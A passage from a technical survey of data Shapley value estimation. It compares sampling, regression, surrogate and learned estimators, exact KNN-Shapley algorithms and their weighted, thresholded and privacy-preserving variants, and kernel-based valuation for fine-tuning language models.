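Only the $M$ averages need to be accurate. If $K$ points stand out, $M$ grows as $K\log(N/K)$ and the number of orders grows as $\log M$. For fixed $K$, the number of trainings then grows as $N\log\log N$, although the paper also states a rate with an extra factor of $\log N$.

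The proof assumes that adding a point never lowers the score. This assumption keeps the random sums small but rules out harmful points, so the guarantee does not cover datasets with damaging labels, where valuation is most useful. The guarantee is also weak when the values are not sparse enough, because the error bound includes a term proportional to the sum of all but the $K$ largest values, divided by $\sqrt K$. In the MNIST sample, half of the total value lay outside the largest 367 values. The term is then about 0.026 of the total, multiplied by a constant, while a vector of 1,000 equal values has a length of only 0.032 of the total. The guarantee therefore rules out very little, even on the dataset that motivated it. On that dataset, the algorithm needed fewer orders than permutation sampling to reach the same error, but its advantage shrank as the number of orders grew.

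### Covering every subset size

*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduces another way to reduce the noise, called Variance Reduced Data Shapley (VRDS). In a random order, the number of points before a given point is random, which adds noise because average contributions differ between subset sizes. VRDS samples each size separately, averages the contributions within it, and then averages over sizes.

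If size $k$ gets $m_k$ samples and its contributions have standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{m_k}.$$

For a fixed total number of samples, this is smallest when $m_k$ is proportional to $\sigma_k$. Since $\sigma_k$ is unknown in advance, Wu and colleagues make $m_k$ proportional to $(k+1)^a$ and recommend $a$ between −1 and −1/2. Setting $a=-1$ follows the same stability bound as δ-Shapley, but VRDS is meant to sample every size, so it still targets the Shapley value.

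They tested it with logistic regression on 100 points from each of nine datasets, using 150 samples per point. The variance was 55 to 79 millionths with permutation sampling and 1.7 to 2.6 millionths with $a=-1$. Sampling every size equally often gave 2.3 to 4.9 millionths, so most of the gain came from covering the sizes evenly. In a separate test with a nearest-neighbour model, for which exact values are available, both methods came close to them.

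These comparisons don't account for the number of models trained. Each VRDS sample requires two trainings and helps estimate the value of only one point. For 100 points, taking 150 samples per point requires 30,000 trainings, while 150 random orders require 15,000. Even if permutation sampling is given twice as many orders, VRDS has 11 to 22 times less variance, and many of its models are quick to train because their subsets are small. However, the proved sample requirement for VRDS is higher than the one for permutation sampling by a factor of $(\ln N+1)^2$, which is about 63 for 1,000 points.

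### Values as regression coefficients

The Shapley values are also the solution of a regression problem. Choose numbers $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq D}\binom{N-2}{|S|-1}^{-1}\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Bigr)^2$$

subject to $\sum_i x_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$. In other words, give every point a price so that the prices in each subset add up to the subset's score as nearly as possible. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the best prices are exactly the Shapley values, even for utilities that are far from additive.

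KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain predictions by their input features, solves this problem on a random sample of subsets. Every score then influences every estimate. But the solution is not an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values. KernelSHAP also requires memory proportional to $N^2$ and computation proportional to $N^3$, as Li and Yu (2024) point out in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*.

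Their own estimator, GELS-Shapley, avoids solving the regression. It draws subset sizes with the same probabilities as group testing and records the average score of the subsets that contain each point. It multiplies these averages by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}$, then adds the same constant to all of them so that they sum to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$. In the duplicate example, the average scores are 0.667 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.6 for $c$. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and adding the constant $-0.7$ gives the Shapley values 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The last step doesn't change the ranking, so someone who needs only a ranking can skip it.

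Li and Yu prove that GELS-Shapley needs about $N(\log N)^3$ trainings. They tested it on 24 training points at a time so they could compute exact values from all 16.8 million subsets. It converged much faster than GELS, their general version for any semivalue, although KernelSHAP was sometimes even faster. Their sequel, *One Sample Fits All* (2024), estimates many semivalues from one set of trained models. For a broad family that includes the Shapley value, it needs on the order of $N\log N$ trainings.

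Good rates do not guarantee small errors at realistic budgets. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) compared these estimators on feature attribution with at least 30 features and 40 evaluations per feature. As a share of the squared length of the true vector, the squared error was 25% for GELS, 6% for the sequel's estimator, and 0.6% for sampling marginal contributions separately for each feature. The reusing estimators probably did worse because, like group testing, they average whole scores, which are much larger than the differences between them. Li and Yu's results may be more favourable because they used tiny training sets, in which one point can change the score a lot.

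### Correcting a surrogate

Witter and colleagues combine reuse with smaller quantities to average. They first fit a surrogate $f$ that predicts a subset's score from its members. The Shapley value is linear in the utility, so

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f).$$

If the surrogate $f$ is a linear function or a collection of decision trees, its Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. Sampling then has to estimate only the correction, $\phi_i(v-f)$. The maximum-sample-reuse estimator for this correction uses every sampled subset in every player's estimate. Its variance normally depends on $v(S)^2$, but here it depends on $(v(S)-f(S))^2$, which is small if the surrogate fits well.

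Fitting and correcting the surrogate with the same subsets would bias the result, because its errors are unusually small on the subsets it was fitted to. Cross-fitting uses separate subsets for the two steps, which keeps the estimates unbiased however badly the surrogate fits. In their experiments, Witter and colleagues split the subsets into ten parts, fitted a surrogate to nine, corrected it with the tenth, repeated this with each part held out, and averaged the results. The number of evaluations needed to reach a given error, measured relative to the surrogate's misfit, grows in proportion to $N$.

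With 40 evaluations per feature on eight datasets, the tree version's average squared error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's, and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP with better-chosen subsets. With few samples, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP did better. The linear version had 17% more error than Leverage SHAP, which is the same method without cross-fitting.

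These experiments valued input features, with dozens of players rather than thousands. For games with at least 30 features, the model being explained was a random forest, because exact values could not otherwise be computed, and this favours a tree-based surrogate. The tree version did seem particularly resistant to noise in the scores, which is encouraging for data valuation because retraining usually produces such noise.

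### Keeping only the odd part

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found that half of the surrogate's work is unnecessary. Write $S^c$ for the points outside $S$. Any utility is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}.$$

The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, because the even part's contributions average to zero over all orders. If point $i$ joins the set $P$ in one order, it joins everything outside $P\cup\{i\}$ in the reversed order. The even part gives a set and its complement the same score, so $i$'s contributions to the even part cancel within each such pair of orders.

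This also explains why paired sampling, which evaluates every sampled subset together with its complement, usually makes regression estimates more accurate. It separates the two parts, so that the irrelevant even part no longer disturbs the fit. Their estimator, OddSHAP, builds on this:

1. Evaluate random subsets and their complements.
2. Fit boosted decision trees to the scores, and use them to find the most important interactions among odd numbers of players.
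3. Fit a regression with those interactions and the single players, and calculate the Shapley values from its coefficients.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight feature-attribution games with 14 to 101 players, using about 100 evaluations per player. It had the best average rank of the estimators they compared, and the lowest error on the four games with 60 or more players. With 101 players, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for regression-adjusted sampling and 2.7 for permutation sampling. But all four of those games were based on tree models, which again suits a method that uses trees to search for interactions. On the two games based on neural networks, regression-adjusted sampling was slightly more accurate.

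With 1,000 training points, 100 evaluations per point would require training 100,000 models. Pairing also makes early stopping impossible, because every small subset is paired with a large one. Group testing and KernelSHAP have a similar drawback because they draw large and small subsets equally often, so the average subset contains half of the data, whereas TMC-Shapley skips most of the large subsets. A method that trains fewer models can therefore save less time than one would expect from the number of models alone.

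### Learned predictors

Another approach is to train a network that outputs values directly, so that the initial computation can be reused for many later valuations. Li and Yu's TrELS does this for a related target, a point's average contribution to random subsets of a large pool. The network takes a point's features and label as input. It is trained so that its predictions for the points in a random subset add up to the subset's score, apart from a learned offset, which means training doesn't require the correct value of any point.

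They trained the network on 10,000 images with 1,000 subset scores per image, or 10 million scores in total. To reduce computation, they trained the model behind each score for only one pass over its subset. They tested the network on 200 images it had not seen. Direct sampling was still less accurate than the network with 20,000 trainings per image, so the network would make up for its initial 10 million trainings after about 500 new images. The rankings were more reliable than the sizes of the values, since the networks that ranked images best did poorly on relative error.

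Stochastic amortization, which Covert and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the network on noisy sampled values instead. If the noise averages to zero, minimising squared error still moves the network's predictions towards the right values, so a rough estimate for each point can be enough.

Such predictors rely on information from similar points, so they have the least information about points unlike the rest. A data cleaner may want to find these points, such as a new kind of labelling error or a record from a new hospital, but the network will assign them values without any indication that the estimates are poorly supported. The new images in Li and Yu's test came from the same datasets as the training images, so the test did not cover this case.

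*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a network for the opposite situation, where the training set stays fixed. The network takes a test example and returns the value of every training point for that prediction. A subset's utility is the confidence that a model trained on it gives to the chosen label. The network is trained on the weighted regression problem above and can then value the training set for a new test example without retraining.

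Training the network still requires many trained models. Sun and colleagues propose stopping each model's training after a few epochs, or grouping the data so that when they value the points in one group, every other group acts as a single player. With 1,000 points in about 32 groups, this leaves about 62 players instead of 1,000, but it also changes the game that defines the Shapley values. They report that such shortcuts can make training the network more than 100 times faster, and that average performance was 2.5 to 13.1 times that of the baselines on a measure they designed. Since the network has one output for each training point, adding a point means retraining the network. Unfamiliar test examples are also a risk, for the same reason that unfamiliar points are in TrELS.

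### The estimators compared

The rates below omit constants and hold the length of the whole error vector fixed, except where the table gives the number of evaluations used in a test.

| Estimator | Trainings | Guarantee | Unbiased | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | $N^2\log N$ | Any bounded utility | Yes, without truncation | 3,000 emails, with truncation |
| Group testing | $N(\log N)^2$ | Any bounded utility | Yes, with the imaginary player | 900 photographs, more with copies |
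| Compressive sensing | $N\log\log N$ | Only for sparse values and no harmful points | No | 1,000 images |
| VRDS | $N^2(\log N)^3$ | Bounded utility | Yes, if every size is sampled | 2,000 images |
| GELS-Shapley | $N(\log N)^3$ | Any bounded utility | Yes | 24 data points |
| Regression-adjusted sampling | $N$; 40 per player in the main test | Error relative to the surrogate's misfit | Yes, with cross-fitting | Features only, at least 30 |
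| OddSHAP | About 100 per player in the test | Exact once it uses every subset | No | 101 features |
| TrELS | 1,000 per point in the test | None for the trained network | No | 10,000 images |
| Fast-DataShapley | Many, but only once per training set | None for unfamiliar examples | No | Several image datasets |

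## Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

A K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) model needs no training. It stores the training examples and gives a new example the most common label among the $K$ stored examples most similar to it. Jia and colleagues showed that computing the exact Shapley values of all $N$ training points for a KNN model takes little more work than sorting a list. Their method, KNN-Shapley, has no sampling error. In practice, it mostly serves as a surrogate for valuing data for another model, with a pretrained network supplying the features used to measure similarity.

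### From the farthest point inwards

Take a single validation example with correct label $y$, and number the training points by their distance from it, so that point 1 is the nearest. Jia and colleagues define the utility as

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)}\mathbf{1}[y_{(k)}=y],$$

where $y_{(k)}$ is the label of the $k$th nearest point in $S$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The utility is the share of the $K$ votes that go to the correct label. If $S$ has fewer than $K$ points, the missing votes count as wrong.

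A new point changes this score only if it becomes one of the $K$ nearest in the subset it is added to. Point $i$ does so when fewer than $K$ of the $i-1$ nearer points are already in the subset. In a random order, point $i$ is equally likely to take any position among the $i$ nearest points, so the probability that it becomes one of the $K$ nearest is $\min(K,i)/i$. With $K=5$, the 1,000th nearest point can change the score in only one of every 200 orders.

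The farthest point is the easiest to value. It never pushes another point out, because it gets a vote only while there is a free place. It then adds $\mathbf{1}[y_N=y]/K$, and the chance of this is $K/N$ (if $N$ is at least $K$), so

$$\phi_N=\frac{\mathbf{1}[y_N=y]}{N}.$$

For the other points, Jia and colleagues use the formula for the difference between two Shapley values, which also underlies group testing. They apply it to points $i$ and $i+1$, which are next to each other in distance. Suppose one of the two joins a subset $S$ that contains neither. Since no other point lies between them, either both would get a vote or neither would, and both would take the same free place or push out the same point. Swapping one for the other therefore changes the score only through their labels, by $(\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]-\mathbf{1}[y_{i+1}=y])/K$, and only if fewer than $K$ nearer points are in $S$.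 The chance of that is again $\min(K,i)/i$, which gives

$$\phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]-\mathbf{1}[y_{i+1}=y]}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

Suppose there are four training points, $K=2$, and every label except that of the second nearest point matches the validation example. The calculation starts with point 4:

| Point | Label matches | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (farthest) | yes | 1/4 | 0.25 |
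| 3 | yes | 0.25 + (1 − 1)/2 × 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | no | 0.25 + (0 − 1)/2 × 2/2 | −0.25 |
| 1 (nearest) | yes | −0.25 + (1 − 0)/2 × 1/1 | 0.25 |

The values sum to 0.5, which is the utility of the full dataset because only one of the two nearest points votes for the correct label. Leave-one-out would give −0.5 to point 2 and zero to the other three.

Sorting takes time proportional to $N\log N$, and the recursion takes a single pass. Because Shapley values are linear in the utility, we can average the results for separate validation examples to get values for the whole validation set. A similar recursion works for regression, where the utility is a negative squared error.

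Valuing sellers who each own many points is harder, because several of the $K$ nearest neighbours can belong to the same seller. The exact algorithm of Jia and colleagues takes time proportional to $M^K$ for $M$ sellers, and they recommend sampling when $M$ or $K$ is large.

### Ten million points

For very large datasets even sorting is slow. A point beyond the $K$ nearest, at rank $i$, gets a vote with probability $K/i$ and then changes the score by at most $1/K$, so its value is at most $1/i$ in size. Jia and colleagues therefore set the value of every point from rank $\max(K,1/\varepsilon)$ onwards to zero, which causes an error of at most $\varepsilon$. To find the remaining neighbours without sorting, they use locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns codes to points so that nearby points often share one. They then search only the training points that share a code with the validation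 example.

They timed both versions with $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, on features from pretrained networks. The times are for one validation example.

| Dataset | Training points | Exact | With hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.78 s | 0.23 s |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 11.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Flickr photographs | 10 million | 203 s | 44 s |

With 1,000 validation examples, the exact calculation for the largest dataset would take about 56 hours on one such machine, although the calculations for different examples can run in parallel. No retraining-based method can handle a dataset close to this size.

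The hashing version is less attractive than the table suggests. An error of 0.1 is about a million times the average value, which is around one ten-millionth. If every label matches the validation example, each point's exact value is $1/N$, but the approximation gives every point zero, so nothing is paid out. The approximation does preserve the order of the nearest points, so it suits ranking better than setting payments. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, also found that the original analysis of its running time relied on a theorem that holds only if all training points are equally far from every validation example. In their corrected analysis, which includes the time to build the hash tables, hashing saves time overall only when validation examples greatly outnumber training points, which is unusual.

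### Free places and soft labels

The original utility divides the number of correct votes by $K$ even when a subset has fewer than $K$ points, so each missing neighbour counts as a wrong vote. With $K=5$, a single correctly labelled point scores 0.2, although a model using only that point would predict the correct label. Wang and Jia instead divide by the number of votes cast, $\min(K,|S|)$, and give the empty set the score of a random guess, $1/C$ for $C$ classes. They call the new values soft-label KNN-Shapley, and computing them takes as long as computing the original ones.

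In the example with four points and two classes, the new values are −0.5 for point 2 and 0.17 for each of the others. Point 2 now lowers the score by 0.5 in every subset it joins. Under the original utility, adding it to the empty set or to a single point did not lower the score, because its wrong vote took an unused neighbour slot.

Wang and Jia report that their version is better at detecting mislabelled points on most datasets. The reason is probably narrower than it looks. The two utilities differ only for subsets smaller than $K$, where every point votes and distance plays no part. The change therefore depends only on whether a point's label matches. Rearranging their recursion shows that it gives every matching point the same bonus relative to the others,

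$$\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1K\right).$$

If the validation set has equally many examples of each class, every training point receives this bonus equally often, whatever its label, so the two methods rank the points identically. Any advantage in finding wrong labels should therefore appear only when some classes are more common than others in the validation set.

### A fixed distance instead of a fixed number

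A point's value depends on everyone else's data, so telling a data owner the value reveals something about the other owners' data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, built an attack that uses changes in KNN-Shapley scores to guess whether a particular example is in the training set. The attack's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.77 across nine datasets and eight choices of $K$. The leak is modest, but it could be larger if the attack were optimised, which they did not try to do, or if several owners pooled their scores.

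The standard protection is differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing any one person's data hardly changes the probability of any output. The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the largest effect one person's data could have on the output. For KNN-Shapley, this effect can be much larger than the values themselves, so the noise would obscure them.

Threshold KNN-Shapley changes the model instead. Every training point within a fixed distance of the validation example votes, however many there are. Points outside are null players with a value of zero, so there is no need to sort and the time is proportional to $N$. Suppose $m$ points lie within the distance, and use the soft-label convention. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the label of point $i$ matches and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the share of matching labels among the other $m-1$. If point $i$ arrives first, it changes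 the score by $t_i-1/C$. If it arrives $j$th, it changes the score by $(t_i-p_i)/j$ on average. All $m$ positions are equally likely, so

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\left[t_i-\frac1C+(t_i-p_i)\left(\frac12+\dots+\frac1m\right)\right].$$

The formula of Wang, Zhu and colleagues uses other people's data only through three simple counts. Adding noise to these counts is enough to make the values private, because anything computed from private counts is also private. In tests on 13 datasets, the version without noise was about as good as ordinary KNN-Shapley at telling good data from bad, and the private version did much better than KNN-Shapley with noise added directly. The drawback is that someone has to choose the distance. A validation example with no training points within that distance provides no information about the value of any training point.

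### Weighted votes

Many applications of KNN give nearer neighbours more weight. The recursion then no longer works, because swapping point $i$ for point $i+1$ changes the weights as well as the labels, and the effect depends on which other points are neighbours. The best method Jia and colleagues found was to enumerate all possible sets of neighbours, which takes time proportional to $N^K$. With 1,000 points and $K=5$, there are about 8 trillion such sets.

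Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024), in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, reduced this to quadratic time by changing the utility in two ways. They score only whether the predicted class is right or wrong (the "hard-label" version), where the earlier utility used the share of the vote. They also round the weights to a small number $W$ of levels, eight in their experiments.

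With two classes, the prediction then depends only on the total weight of the correct votes minus that of the wrong ones, and a tie counts as correct. Suppose a correctly labelled point with a weight of 3 units joins a subset that has a free place. It turns a wrong prediction into a right one exactly when the total was −3, −2 or −1. The point can therefore be valued by counting the subsets with each total. Dynamic programming builds up these counts by adding one point at a time, without listing the subsets. Valuing all the points takes time proportional to $WK^2N^2$.

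They also offer a faster approximation, which ignores subsets whose relevant neighbours extend beyond a chosen rank, such as $\sqrt N$. It always gives a value the right sign and never overstates its magnitude. Because it is deterministic, it preserves the null-player and symmetry axioms, unlike sampling.

Wang, Mittal and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in each of 13 datasets and tested how well the values identified them. With $K=5$, exact weighted values had a higher AUROC than unweighted soft-label values on all 13 datasets, averaging 0.86 against 0.77. The approximation to the weighted values averaged 0.84, though on a fraud dataset it reduced AUROC from 0.75 to 0.60. Weighting probably helps because a wrong vote lowers the value of a correctly labelled point less when the point is far from the validation example.

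### Weighted regression in near-linear time

In weighted regression, the model predicts the weighted average of its neighbours' target values, which requires dividing by the neighbours' total weight. This total changes from subset to subset. Wang, Mittal and Jia excluded soft-label classifiers, which involve the same division, because hardly any two subsets would have the same marginal contribution, so counting subsets with equal contributions would not help. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, sum the subsets' utilities instead. This is enough because the Shapley value is a weighted sum of utilities, and the utilities of subsets with the same total weight are easy to add up.

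Let the weights be whole numbers $a_j$ from 1 to $W$, and let $r_j=a_j(y_j-y)$ be the weighted difference between the target $y_j$ of point $j$ and the validation target $y$. For a set of at most $K$ points, let $A$ be the sum of the weights and $R$ the sum of the $r_j$. The prediction error is $R/A$, so the utility under squared loss is $-R^2/A^2$.

Lyu and Peng give an example with four points, whose weights are 2, 1, 1 and 2 and whose targets are 6, 3, 8 and 4. The validation target is 5. Four of the pairs have a total weight of 3, with $R$ equal to 0, 5, −4 and 1. All four utilities are different, but their sum is simply $-(0+25+16+1)/9$. The algorithm can therefore forget the individual pairs and keep three numbers for the group:

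- $n_0$, the number of sets in it,
- $n_1$, the sum of their $R$,
- $n_2$, the sum of their $R^2$.

When point $j$ joins every set in a group with total weight $\omega$, the utilities of the enlarged sets add up to

$$-\frac{n_2+2r_jn_1+r_j^2n_0}{(\omega+a_j)^2}.$$

The algorithm applies this to the two ways in which a point can affect a prediction. In a subset with fewer than $K$ points it joins the neighbours. In a larger one it may replace the farthest of the $K$ neighbours, say point $e$. Points beyond $e$ then have no influence, and the Shapley weights of all the subsets that differ only in those points add up to

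$$\frac{1}{e}\binom{e-1}{K}^{-1},$$

the weight of a subset of size $K$ in a game with only $e$ players.

A table with one entry for each subset size and total weight holds the three numbers of every group, and adding a point to the table takes about $WK^2$ operations. Building a separate table for each training point would again take quadratic time. Lyu and Peng instead build the tables once with all the points in them, and subtract each point's contribution when valuing that point. Because every step is linear in the table entries, they also sum the tables for the different replaced neighbours in advance. After sorting, the total time is proportional to $WK^2N$. Zhang and colleagues had already shared tables in a similar way for Banzhaf values of unweighted classifiers.

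The same construction gives exact values for weighted soft-label classifiers and removes a factor of $N$ from the hard-label algorithm. On a laptop, valuing 10,000 synthetic points for one validation example with $K=5$ took 0.87 seconds, compared with 71.5 seconds when each point had its own table. Valuing a million points took 83 seconds.

Real weights usually come from a smooth function of distance, and rounding them to eight levels changes the ranking somewhat. Lyu and Peng measure agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between rounded and unrounded weights it averaged 0.96, and was 0.89 in the worst case. To avoid rounding, they use the identity

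$$\frac{1}{A^2}=\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-tA}\,dt.$$

For a fixed $t$, the factor $e^{-tA}$ is a product with one term for each neighbour. Adding a point multiplies it by $e^{-ta_j}$, where $a_j$ can now be any positive number, so subsets don't need to be grouped by total weight. A weighted sum over a limited number of values of $t$ then approximates the integral to any chosen tolerance. "Certified" in the title means that the error bound always holds, whereas a sampling bound holds only with high probability. The proof for the fast version assumes exact arithmetic. Lyu and Peng tested ordinary computer arithmetic by experiment, and the error stayed within the tolerance in all 72,000 runs on small instances.

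### Where exact computation stops

The running time is proportional to the number of weight levels, which doubles with every extra bit of precision. Lyu and Peng prove that no exact algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because the answer may be too long to write out. With 41 training points, 40-bit weights and $K=41$, a Shapley value written as a fraction in lowest terms can have a denominator of at least $2^{39}$ bits, or about 69 gigabytes, although the same value is easy to approximate closely.

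With the absolute loss, which is the size of the error without squaring, the Shapley value can be short to write down and still be #P-hard to compute, even without weights. The proof uses the kink in the absolute value at zero. For a whole number $u$, the expression $|u+1|-2|u|+|u-1|$ is 2 if $u=0$, and 0 otherwise. Comparing a point's Shapley values at its original target, a slightly higher one and a slightly lower one therefore gives the number of subsets of the other targets that add up to an exact total, and counting these subsets is itself #P-hard. The squared loss has no kink, so the same comparison gives the same result whatever the targets are.

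These results have limited practical importance because they concern values of $K$ that grow with the dataset, and most users choose a value of about 5. They do explain why the fast algorithm for squared loss does not carry over to every other loss.

### Exact values against sampling

Lyu and Peng tested whether exact values improve on permutation sampling by giving both methods the same computing time on 17 regression datasets, with $K=5$ and eight weight levels. The sampler used the same utility as the exact method and skipped points that could not enter the neighbourhood. The table gives medians.

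| Training points | τ with exact values, 10 validation examples | τ with exact values, 100 validation examples | Top 10% that changes between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.93 | not run | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | not run | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 40% |
| 30,000 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 62% |

The last column compares two runs of 3,000 orders each, with 10 validation examples. A τ of 0.34 means that a third of all pairs are in the wrong order.

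A likely reason for the decline is that distant points are rarely among the nearest neighbours. Among 100,000 points, the one ranked 50,000th by distance from a validation example enters the five nearest in one order out of 10,000. In 3,000 orders it will usually never do so, and its estimate for that example will be exactly zero. This would also explain why more validation examples help, since a point far from one may be close to another.

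Some of the figures overstate the exact algorithm's advantage. The τ of 0.34 comes from runs in which a busy cluster slowed the sampler more than the exact algorithm. With a fixed 3,000 orders, τ was 0.45. The datasets also differ from row to row, because few are large enough for the last two rows. But on the three largest datasets, with 100 validation examples, τ still fell from 0.92 at 3,000 points to 0.64 at 100,000. A better sampler helped mainly with small datasets. Owen sampling, which draws subsets with varying inclusion probabilities and pairs each with its complement, reached 0.97 at 150 points but only 0.38 at 100,000.

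The better ranking made no difference to the usual applications. Lyu and Peng shifted the targets of 10% of the training points by three standard deviations and tried to identify those points from their values. With 150 training points, exact values had an AUROC of 0.959 and permutation sampling with 200 orders had 0.960. With 8,000 points, the figures were 0.963 and 0.962. Data-OOB, which scores each point by how well models trained without it predict its target, had an AUROC of 0.984 with 150 points.

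They also removed the most valuable tenth of the training points and refitted the model. Removing the top points by exact value hurt the model more than removing the sampler's top points in 19 of 39 cases, about what chance would give. Removing the least valuable tenth also showed no clear difference between the methods. As in the comparison of G-Shapley with TMC-Shapley, a rough estimate was enough to find the badly corrupted points, and most of the sampler's mistakes probably involve points with nearly equal values.

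Exact values matter more when payments to data owners depend on them. With 100,000 points, most of the owners ranked in the top tenth by one run of the sampler would fall outside it in another run, so they would have no reason to accept the result.

Weighting also helped less here than in the classification tests of Wang, Mittal and Jia. With $K=5$, weighted values were only 0.003 better than unweighted ones at finding shifted targets.

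### What a nearest-neighbour surrogate leaves out

KNN-Shapley is exact only for a nearest-neighbour model. If the values are meant to describe a neural network, none of the error bounds above covers the difference between the two models' values.

Jia and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that KNN on deep-network features often predicts about as well as logistic regression on the same features. With $K=5$, KNN reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87% for logistic regression, and 84% on ImageNet, compared with 82%. To value data for a deep network, they suggest using the inputs to its last layer as features and choosing $K$ so that the KNN model performs like the network.

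But similar accuracy is weak evidence for similar values, since two models can make equally many mistakes while relying on different training points. Jia and colleagues' direct comparison used the small iris dataset, where the values for KNN and logistic regression were correlated. In Ghorbani and Zou's experiment with health centres, the values under these two kinds of model agreed only weakly. Even a small change of model can matter more than sampling error. With 150 points and $K=5$, Lyu and Peng found that exact values for unweighted KNN had a τ of 0.91 with the exact weighted values, while estimates for the weighted model from 3,000 sampled permutations reached 0.94. Jia, Wu and colleagues tested KNN surrogates more broadly in a 2021 benchmark.

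For any validation example, the recursion gives two training points the same value if they have the same label and are consecutive when ranked by distance from it, a limitation that Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Logistic regression can treat such points quite differently, for instance if one lies much closer to the boundary between the classes. A training point in a KNN model also has no effect on predictions for examples far away from it, whereas in logistic regression or a neural network every point shifts parameters that all predictions share. *Local Shapley* applies the idea of a small set of relevant training points to other models.

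Perhaps the greatest limitation of KNN-Shapley is that its features are fixed. When a network learns from scratch, its training data also shape the features, and a rare kind of image may be valuable mainly because the network learns to recognise something new from it. KNN-Shapley does not count this value because it uses the same features for every subset. If those features come from a network trained on the data being valued, as suggested for deep networks, even the smallest subset benefits from features that the whole dataset helped to produce, and wrong labels may already have distorted them.

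The values also depend on the features used to measure distance between examples. In a dataset of dog and fish photographs, Jia and colleagues found that the dogs received higher values. Training photographs of fish were more often close to test photographs of dogs than training dogs were to test fish, so the fish cast more wrong votes. Features from a different pretrained network could change the distances between the same photographs, and therefore their values.

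## Avoiding retraining with kernels, local supports and formulas for whole datasets

Nearest-neighbour surrogates are fast because they leave out how the real model learns. Other methods keep more of the learning process and still avoid training a model for every subset. Some value single examples, and others value each contributor's whole dataset.

### Kernel regression in place of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on labelled examples of a particular task. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, propose FreeShap, which values these examples without fine-tuning a language model for each subset. It relies on the observation that fine-tuning often changes the parameters only slightly. For small changes, the output is close to a linear function of the parameters:

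$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\psi(x)(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad \psi(x)=\frac{\partial f(x;\theta_0)}{\partial\theta_0}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained parameters, and $\psi(x)$ measures how much the output for $x$ changes with each of them. Since $\psi(x)$ stays fixed during training, fine-tuning roughly amounts to fitting a linear model on the features $\psi(x)$.

The neural tangent kernel of two examples is $K(x,x')=\psi(x)\psi(x')^\top$. It measures how much a training step on one example also moves the output for the other. The linear model fitted to a subset $S$, with inputs $X_S$ and labels $Y_S$, predicts

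$$f_S(x)=K(x,X_S)\,K(X_S,X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S.$$

The kernel of two examples does not depend on the rest of the training set, so FreeShap computes one matrix for the full dataset and picks out the rows and columns that each subset needs. It then uses ordinary permutation sampling, with truncation on larger datasets, but solves a system of linear equations instead of fine-tuning the model each time. Solving the system from scratch for $k$ examples takes time proportional to $k^3$. When examples are added one at a time, updating the previous solution takes time proportional to only $k^2$.

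Once the initial matrix is computed, the time to evaluate each subset doesn't depend on the size of the language model. FreeShap was sometimes faster for Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, than for the much smaller BERT, because Llama 2 needed fewer examples to approach its final accuracy, so truncation stopped the pass through each ordering of the examples earlier.

Wang and colleagues compared FreeShap with permutation sampling that fine-tuned BERT, using 200 random orders. They also tested G-Shapley, which trains for a single pass. The table gives rank correlations with the values obtained by fine-tuning, measured on 50 training examples.

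| Task | FreeShap, 500 examples | FreeShap, 1,000 examples | G-Shapley, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

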